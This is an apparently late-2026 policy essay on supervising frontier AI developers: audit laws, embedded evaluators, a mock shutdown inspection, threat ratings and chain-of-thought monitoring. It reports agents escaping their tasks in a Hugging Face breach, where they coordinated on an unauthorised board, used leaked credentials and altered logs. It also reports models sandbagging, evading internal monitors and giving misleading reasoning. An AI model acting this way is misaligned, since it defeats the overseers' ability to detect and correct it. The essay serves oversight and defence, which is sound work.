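An NRC task force made 51 recommendations. The agency ordered thorough examinations of the lids on all reactors of this general type and improved its inspectors' training and guidance on this kind of corrosion. It kept Davis-Besse closed until March 2004 and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million.

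An AI supervisor would face similar pressure whenever a stop would delay a major release. It should therefore set the conditions for a stop in advance, so that the official who has to order one isn't weighing the developer's costs when making the decision.

### Checks on AI developers in December 2026

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model, either directly or through experts it appoints. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model's interface or source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office does this work on the Commission's behalf. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June, can trigger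 the Commission's investigative powers by alerting it to a specific risk. The articles granting these powers do not provide for surprise visits to a developer's offices. The Office's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach is an early test of how it will use these powers.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Each developer will choose its own auditor, and nobody can yet tell how much these auditors will see in practice.

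California signed two AI audit laws in September, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Neither law obliges a developer to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors, and from January 2029 only those on it may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". A developer sued over harm from its model can offer an SB 813 audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

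Neither system is running yet. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria for approving verifiers. According to Mondaq, the register must open by 1 December 2027.

The only federal arrangement is the voluntary White House accord of September, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The table compares these arrangements, except Illinois's, with the two schemes developers set up themselves.

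| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Guaranteed access | Who sees the findings | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Documents and the model, on request | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | Orders to change, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |
| California's audit laws | The developer, if it wants an audit | None, as no audit is compulsory | The client. The state gets a yearly report on an approved verifier's methods and funding | Nothing automatic for the developer. A bad auditor can lose its registration |
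| White House accord | The company | None in law | No legal duty to tell anyone | No legal penalty |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | The public, after limited redactions | METR can publish, but can't order a change |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | OpenAI and, after redactions, the public | The assessors can publish, but can't order a change |

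### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, as outsiders usually did, could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, now sells embedded evaluation, but its argument fits the agent incidents of 2026, many of which involved training or internal tests.

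In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that it had started with six people from METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

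Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026, in Spanish) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to the resident examiners in large banks. The office and system access is similar, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

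OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors with separate jobs:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developer's controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including any that the company's own monitors missed.
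- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Suppose an engineer tells one of Apollo's assessors that his team switched off a monitor for a weekend. If he isn't on OpenAI's list of approved staff, the assessor must involve the company before discussing the matter in any depth, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She can't look for his messages about it either, because assessors can't read the company's internal chat. Apollo's terms, quoted in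 Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow it to publish the engineer's account only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the scheme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's promise, and he thinks Goodfire's part looks like ordinary contract work. His view seems fair, but Apollo's right to describe the limits on its work, which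 Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", is still valuable because readers can at least see which questions the company did not let it examine.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Auditors can reach the same verdict on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers should have in a verdict.

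Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, assume less and examine the company as a whole. They assume still less at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they can rule out deception by the company on any point that matters. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't think anyone can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit.

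On this scale, METR's work at Anthropic looks like an attempt at AAL-2. A clean report from it would not prove that Anthropic has hidden nothing, since no auditor can currently offer such proof. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that sell or perform such assessments and would gain if more developers needed them, but the paper openly describes what its proposed auditors can't do.

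Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change. A finding that a shutdown mechanism works should expire when the developer rewrites the mechanism, even if the next annual audit is months away.

### Putting California's law into practice

Under California's frontier AI law, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace named its study of the law, *Trust but Verify* (2026), after this approach. The law is weaker on checking than on trust. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that it does not require an independent audit and has no dedicated regulator.

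The Carnegie study identifies several choices that California must make early on, including which companies to treat as covered. Companies often keep secret how much computing power a model used, so one that wrongly considers itself exempt may never file anything. Officials could exchange information with the EU, whose lower threshold should cover the same company sooner.

Officials must also decide how detailed a developer's safety framework has to be. An inspector can check a promise to stop a dangerous model within five seconds, but not a promise to stop it "promptly". Officials also have to choose which incident reports to read first. The study adds that California needs to strengthen its supply of competent evaluators, because these choices will matter little without them.

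On 18 November Newsom published the advice of a four-member expert panel, which would give the state a much larger role. The state would set baseline standards and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel's proposals would license auditors and require developers of large systems to show that they can shut their models down. None of this was law in early December. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had pledged to follow through, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

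### An inspection of a shutdown claim

Suppose a state gives its inspectors the power to check such claims, and a developer's framework promises that it can stop every agent in training, testing or internal use within five seconds of a command. An inspector arrives at 7 a.m. on a Sunday without warning. She asks for these records within an hour, which leaves little time to tidy them:

- the developer's list of every job that was running agents at 6 a.m., with the model and the team
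- the cloud provider's record of the machines in use at that time, which the provider sends directly to her
- the results of every shutdown drill in the past year, including those that failed or that staff abandoned
- all changes to the shutdown software since the last successful drill
- the names of everyone who can give the command, and the duty roster
- any jobs that the developer has exempted from the command, with the reasons

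The developer lists 2,340 jobs, but the provider's record shows 2,400. Of the 60 missing jobs, 36 are ordinary data processing. The other 24 run agents on an old research model. In July, OpenAI similarly found another version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack still running after it had shut down the rest.

The inspector draws 120 of the listed jobs at random and adds all 24 unlisted ones. If 2.5% of the listed jobs would ignore a stop command, her chance of catching at least one is

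1 − (1 − 0.025)¹²⁰ ≈ 95%.

She then gives the engineer on duty the 144 job numbers and a mock alarm. She measures the time from the alarm to the stop command, and from the command to each agent's last action. She takes the time of the last action from network records, because the developer's own screen might show a job as stopped when it has only received the command. Later she repeats the drill on 20 of the jobs with the main control console switched off, so that the engineer has to use the backup.

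In the main drill, the engineer takes four minutes to give the command. Of the 120 listed jobs, 119 stop in time and one takes 11 seconds. Nine of the 24 unlisted jobs carry on until the engineer cuts off their machines by hand. The inspector could record the following:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| One listed job took 11 seconds | The claim is false, because it covers every agent |
| 24 jobs running agents were missing from the list, and nine ignored the command | A serious breach, because the developer can't reliably stop agents it has lost track of |
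| The engineer took four minutes to act | No breach of the claim, but a weakness to fix |
| Drill records left out a failure, or somebody altered a log (if she finds this) | A separate breach with a heavier penalty, because supervision depends on honest records |

The four minutes matter more than the 11 seconds because, in the earlier example of 1,000 agents that each took two outside actions a minute, the agents would have taken 8,000 actions before the engineer gave the command. A developer can keep its promise and still be far too slow if the promise covers the wrong period.

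A perfect drill wouldn't have proved the claim either, because a sample of 120 can miss a few faulty jobs. The inspector should report how many jobs she tested and the failure rate she could have missed, rather than certify that every agent will stop.

The developer should get a few days to correct factual errors in the inspector's report. The developer should run only agents on a complete list until it passes a second surprise drill with a new sample. No American AI law in force gives an official the power to carry out this inspection.

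### Scarce experts and the risk of capture

Governments may struggle to find enough people for this work, although there are few firms to supervise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. A shutdown drill needs good network engineers more than it needs AI researchers. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities is much harder, and a supervisor would probably have to hire outside specialists, as British bank regulators do.

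AI tools can help with the reading, but they create a conflict of interest when they come from the developer being supervised. TNW reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' messages, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A supervisor should have its own computing budget and use another developer's model to check the results.

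Even honest supervisors risk capture, which means coming to serve the firms they supervise. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers keep working with them. Newsom's panel suggested that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors. This would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, though the state could develop favourites of its own.

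The same few experts also move between research, government and the developers. After working on the Carnegie study, one contributor joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the study. Waiting periods and regular rotation, as at nuclear plants, are a better remedy than a ban on such moves, which would leave even fewer experts willing to work for the public.

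### Paper audits and small fines

An annual audit can easily become a paperwork exercise. Khan criticises an audit proposal from OpenAI because the auditor would test only whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. A developer with a vague framework could pass every year. Standards set by the state would help, as would letting inspectors choose which controls to test. The Davis-Besse inspectors had plenty of documents, but someone had to clean the reactor lid and examine it to find the corrosion.

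The fines in American AI law are small. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion earns California's maximum fine of $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. Only the attorney general can seek that fine, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Larger claims are possible under other laws. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit comes after the damage and may take years to resolve.

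Bank supervisors can limit a bank's growth, a sanction that a rich bank can't simply pay as it would a fine. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, which had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management. The limit lasted until 2025. An AI supervisor could similarly cap the number of agents a developer runs, or the computing it uses for training, until the developer passes a new inspection. A mistaken cap would be expensive, so the developer should be able to appeal quickly, but the cap should stay in place while a court hears the case.

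## Which tools fit which AI threats

A cap on the number of agents a developer may run limits the damage if some of them break out, but it does nothing about a stolen copy of a model. The other tools that banks, nuclear plants and airlines use also work against some threats and not others, so a rule-writer has to match them to particular threats.

### The rating rule

A tool may prevent a harm, detect it, limit it or only record it. It can do more than record the harm only if three conditions hold. Somebody must be able to observe the event, or see beforehand the weakness that would allow it. They must have time to act before serious harm occurs. And they must be able to reverse or contain the harm.

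A tool is strong against a threat if all three conditions hold when it is in place, partial if one is in doubt, and weak if one clearly fails, however well it does on the other two. For example, a perfect recording of a theft is little help if the thief has escaped and nobody can recover what he took.

The ratings should also assume that somebody is trying to get around the tool. Ansari (2026) applies this principle in *Beyond Training* to twenty ways of governing AI models while people are using them, and chooses the more cautious rating where sources disagree. Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. But those fifteen are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are no more than moderately skilled. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A second rater agreed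 on five of seven ratings and was one step more cautious on the other two, so such ratings are reasonable but not precise.

### Theft of model weights

A thief gets a login from a careless or bribed employee, or from a supplier, and uses it to reach the machine that stores the model's weights. He copies the weights to his own computers, where he can run the model and retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards. The developer's filters, monitors and stop commands can't stop him, because they work only on systems the developer controls.

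The copying is observable, since a very large file has to cross the developer's network. How much time there is depends on the speed of the connection. At one gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte file is gone in about 17 minutes. If the developer caps all outgoing traffic from those machines at 10 megabytes a second, the theft takes

1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

An engineer who didn't see the alarm until the next morning could still stop that theft. But the alarm should cut the connection automatically, because after about 17 minutes the thief would pass the 1% tolerance suggested earlier.

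A developer can contain the harm from a theft of model weights until the thief has copied the whole file, since part of it is probably of little use. After the copy is complete, the harm is irreversible. Mock thefts and live monitoring are therefore strong tools against this threat. A report filed 72 hours later is a weak one because the thief keeps the model, though it may help the police look for the thief and warn others to expect attacks.

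### An agent outside its task

The Hugging Face breach began when agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. By Greenblatt's account, an agent posted the first message on the main unauthorised message board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. On the morning of 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. On the afternoon of 11 July, another ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

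OpenAI therefore had almost three days between the first message and the worst of the break-in, and the agents left traces on its systems throughout. A person could have stopped them in that time. Once many agents have a route out, they can act much faster, so the developer also needs the automatic stop described earlier.

Most of the harm was reversible, since Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its machines, so reporting works much better here than after a theft of model weights. A victim who hears promptly can change passwords and close the flaw before anyone else uses it. But the developer has to notice the event first. If that takes 72 days, as it did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the report comes too late to do much more than record what happened.

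Which tool fits also depends on what the agent can access. If it deletes the only copy of a hospital's records or copies its own weights to an outside server, reporting the incident quickly can't undo the damage.

### Six threats and four tools

The ratings in the table are judgements made under this rule. They assume the adversary is a skilled criminal group or the model itself. Several would be lower if the adversary were a state intelligence service, which has more patience and could recruit a cloud provider's staff. Supervision has no column because inspectors mainly check whether the other tools work.

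| Threat | Supplier controls | Testing | Monitoring and stopping | Reporting and investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Partial (prevents): encryption and access rules help, but a provider that runs the model may be able to reach it | Strong (prevents): a mock theft reveals gaps while the developer can still close them | Strong (limits): a cap on outgoing data leaves time to cut the connection | Weak (records): nobody can recall the copy |
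| Agent outside its task | Strong (prevents): developer and evaluator can both check the test network beforehand | Partial (prevents): tests cover known ways out, and the agent may find another | Strong (limits): outside connections are visible, and software can halt agents in seconds | Strong (limits), given live monitoring: victims can still change passwords and close the flaw |
| Model deceiving its developer | Weak (no effect): the deception starts in the developer's own training | Weak (detects some): a model that recognises a test may behave well until it ends | Partial (limits): network records show forbidden actions but not hidden aims | Weak (records): a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed |
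| Misuse by customers | Partial (prevents): resellers can check who a customer is, but not what he intends | Partial (prevents): testers find some gaps in the filters, and attackers find others | Partial (limits): there is time to stop a long fraud, but one answer about a weapon may be enough | Weak (records): the developer sees the request but seldom the harm |
| Unnoticed loss of quality | Partial (prevents): notice of updates covers the supplier's changes, but not changes among the firm's customers | Strong (detects): known cases reveal a decline in days or weeks, and the firm can correct most decisions | Partial (limits): switching helps only if the fallback does better | Weak (records): a slow decline has no clear moment to start a deadline |
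| AI speeding up AI research | Weak (records): computing bills show how much research there is, not what it leads to | Weak (detects): the next model may arrive before the tests end | Weak (no effect): no single event shows when to stop | Weak (records): regular figures show the trend but don't slow it |

### Deception and the limits of reasoning logs

A model may learn to deceive if training rewards it for results it got improperly. If it does, its monitor detects nothing wrong, and the developer trusts a false result and gives the model more access. This threat doesn't meet the rule's first condition, because nobody observes the event.

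Developers look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists the conditions for this to work. The model must need the chain of thought to solve hard problems, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than by watching actions alone.

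A chain of thought is unfaithful when it doesn't reflect the model's real computation. The model may make up reasons for an answer it has already reached, write text that helps it calculate without describing the calculation, or hide information in innocent-looking wording. No single test detects all three of these problems.

The leading developers all reported difficulties monitoring their models' chains of thought in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages and reports that Astra breaks security restrictions less often overall.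 Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind described monitoring its Gemini 4 Argon model as "more challenging compared to past models", although the text remained legible. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) had already advised preparing for the loss of this kind of monitoring. The company expects to rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if a model tries to get around them.

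Logs can mislead investigators, as happened when Anthropic investigated the break-ins its models committed during Irregular's tests. Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to have attacked real companies because they believed the targets were simulated, as they had written in their reasoning. It has since withdrawn that explanation and concedes that it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

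Anthropic's researchers tested the explanation by restarting Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, but could not find a single root cause in the training.

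When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that review the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they were also misled by the model's false reasoning that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Even finding the right logs is difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests with internet access. It didn't discover a fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

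Investigators should therefore separate what an agent did from why it did it. Network records and the victim's logs can usually establish what it did, even where agents have altered some of their own records, as a few did in the Hugging Face case. The agent's reasoning is only its own account of why it acted, and experiments like Anthropic's are better evidence. Rule-writers should define reportable events by actions where they can. Otherwise, whether California's clause on deception applies may depend on why an agent acted, which can't be determined from logs.

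### Misuse, manipulation and the gaps in harm scales

A customer who wants help with a crime may disguise his request or split it into harmless-looking parts. If the request gets past the filter, the model helps, and he uses the answer where the developer can't see. The police may later learn of the harm without seeing the conversation.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied how well reporting criteria handle such cases. They built an eight-step flowchart from existing rules on AI, health, finance and nuclear safety, and applied it to ten incidents to decide which needed an international response. Five were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's model.

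The scale worked less well for manipulation and psychological harm. At the peak of one incident, users of xAI's Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. Another case drew on OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people a week, or 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Both cases scored three out of five in several categories of harm but did not reach four, the level for severe harm, in any category. The scale had no descriptions that fitted distress or lost dignity, and no way to add up scores across categories. Gomez and colleagues still escalated both by grouping the individual cases and judging the total severe. That seems right, but it rests on the assessors' judgement because the scale has no rule for such a total.

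The loss-of-control case exposed a gap in definitions. A coding agent had researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who rejected its contribution to a software project. The flowchart makes loss of developer control a reason for immediate escalation, yet applying it to this incident produced only an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or model, so it would have been hard to show whose control the agent had escaped. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for catastrophic and existential risks. An authority that collected reports under both definitions would count very different things.

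Gomez and colleagues argue for escalating before anyone is hurt when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. The table rates reporting weak in largely these circumstances. A report can still be useful there if an earlier event triggers it. Countries must report smallpox, for example, from the first case. For AI, the trigger could be a model giving someone real help with a biological weapon, whether or not the developer knows what that person did with the help.

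Continuous harms need a different trigger, because a rule triggered by the existence of harm would apply all the time. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. If OpenAI's figure rose from 0.07% to 0.10% with the same number of users, more than 200,000 additional people a week would show those signs, and the company would have to report the increase. Developers would need to agree on what to count. Anthropic publishes a different measure, of conversations that could weaken users' independent judgement, so nobody can compare the two companies.

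The study covers only ten incidents, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. Its results are enough to identify gaps in the rules, but not to estimate how many incidents fall into them.

### Threats that build up slowly

If a model's quality declines unnoticed, the firm acts on its wrong answers until somebody checks them against the facts. The daily test of known cases described earlier works well against this threat because the decline is measurable and a lender can usually reconsider an application it wrongly refused.

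AI-driven acceleration of AI research also builds up slowly, but nobody can test for it in the same way. Models write more of the code and run more of the experiments, so better models arrive sooner. Each model then gets less testing before it helps build the next one.

Suppose a developer needs six weeks to test a new model and produces one every 12 weeks. Each model is then fully tested for the second half of its time as the newest version. If research speeds up and a new model appears every four weeks, each one is replaced two weeks before its tests end. The developer could file every report on time, stay within every tolerance and still rely on models it had not finished testing. If one of those models had a fault, there would be nothing to investigate until it caused an incident, and by then several later models might share the fault.

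### The case against borrowing from other industries

Critics can argue that these tools work elsewhere only because of conditions frontier AI lacks. Banks have decades of records on fraud and failed systems to help them judge what is plausible, while AI developers have very few comparable records. In a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse are highly uncertain for lack of historical data.

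AI systems also change too fast for established risk management, which begins by defining a system's purpose and boundaries. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the products around it. A description of the system can therefore go out of date when a customer connects a new tool. They also warn that some safety practices emerging at AI developers may undermine established risk management, so adding more rules from other industries could increase confusion.

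A model that recognises an inspection may pass it and behave differently the next day. Inspectors don't have this problem with a faulty valve or with the computer that keeps a bank's accounts, even though banks do face clever adversaries.

The most serious objection is that some AI harms may be too large to learn from. Airlines became safer partly by studying crashes, which was possible because each crash left the rest of the industry intact. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, concludes that detecting and then responding "may be structurally inadequate" for the gravest incidents, however fast the detection. It adds that reporting without enforcement only documents incidents faster. Not all participants endorsed these points.

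The objections are convincing for deception, accelerating research, and misuse that could kill large numbers of people. They are much less convincing for theft of weights and escaped agents, where the weak points are often ordinary passwords and network connections. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test networks had been isolated as intended. Inspectors in other industries have long experience finding such faults.

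### What precursor events can teach

Smaller failures are now common enough to study without waiting for a catastrophe, which is the best reply to the critics. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in one report and wants developers to log such incidents systematically.

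Developers are already turning incidents into tests. OpenAI based one on the Hugging Face breach, to check whether a model goes beyond its target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

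These are the companies' own results, and they cover failures the companies already knew about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. That caution is needed because, as mentioned earlier, Astra attempted attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations.

Precursors are also weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. After roughly 30 incidents without a catastrophe, the chance that such an incident becomes one could still be almost one in ten, as with the 30 clean shutdown drills described earlier. Ruling out a chance of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 incidents without a catastrophe. Even that would hold only if future models fail in the same ways as present ones.

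Visible precursors may also become rarer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If models become better at hiding what they do, the number of reported incidents could fall while the danger grows. An authority should therefore not relax its rules because reports have become rarer, unless tests with planted violations show that monitors still catch such violations.

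### What other instruments must do

Deception by a model calls for conditions on its use and release, because the developer may be unable to detect the deception afterwards. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff may use them. A law could require this of every frontier developer and let an outsider judge the result. It could also set a minimum standard for monitoring. For example, a developer might have to catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts before its agents could work without human approval for each important action. The 95% figure is illustrative and would have to rise as models improve.

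Publishing the evidence would help but may not be enough. Davies and Bearman want developers to report five measures of how well outsiders can monitor a model's reasoning, and to give qualified third parties access to the raw text and relevant details of the model's design. At least one developer has reported each measure, but none reports all five. They note that OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline in monitorability and released the model anyway, which suggests that concern for reputation won't always prevent a release.

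The risk of AI accelerating AI research calls for conditions on training. A rule could require developers to finish testing one model before using it to build the next, which would make the pace of research depend on the pace of testing. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier development. Coordination is important because a developer that waited alone would fall behind. A rule could also limit how much research AI systems may do without a person approving the experiments.

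Checking who customers are before serving them, another idea from finance, is more useful against misuse than incident reporting. Ansari notes that the providers who rent out computing power for training also run models for customers, and could in principle check identities and keep records for both. Doing so is harder when software sends huge numbers of small requests, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy. These checks also can't reach people who run an open-weight or stolen model themselves.

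No single regulator could control a model running in many countries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* concludes that no nation could manage a major loss-of-control incident without other nations' cooperation, unless it violated their sovereignty. Its response framework doesn't cover how governments would detect and verify such an incident. They would need to agree beforehand on how to do this, what evidence one country could demand from another, and who could order a data centre to shut down.
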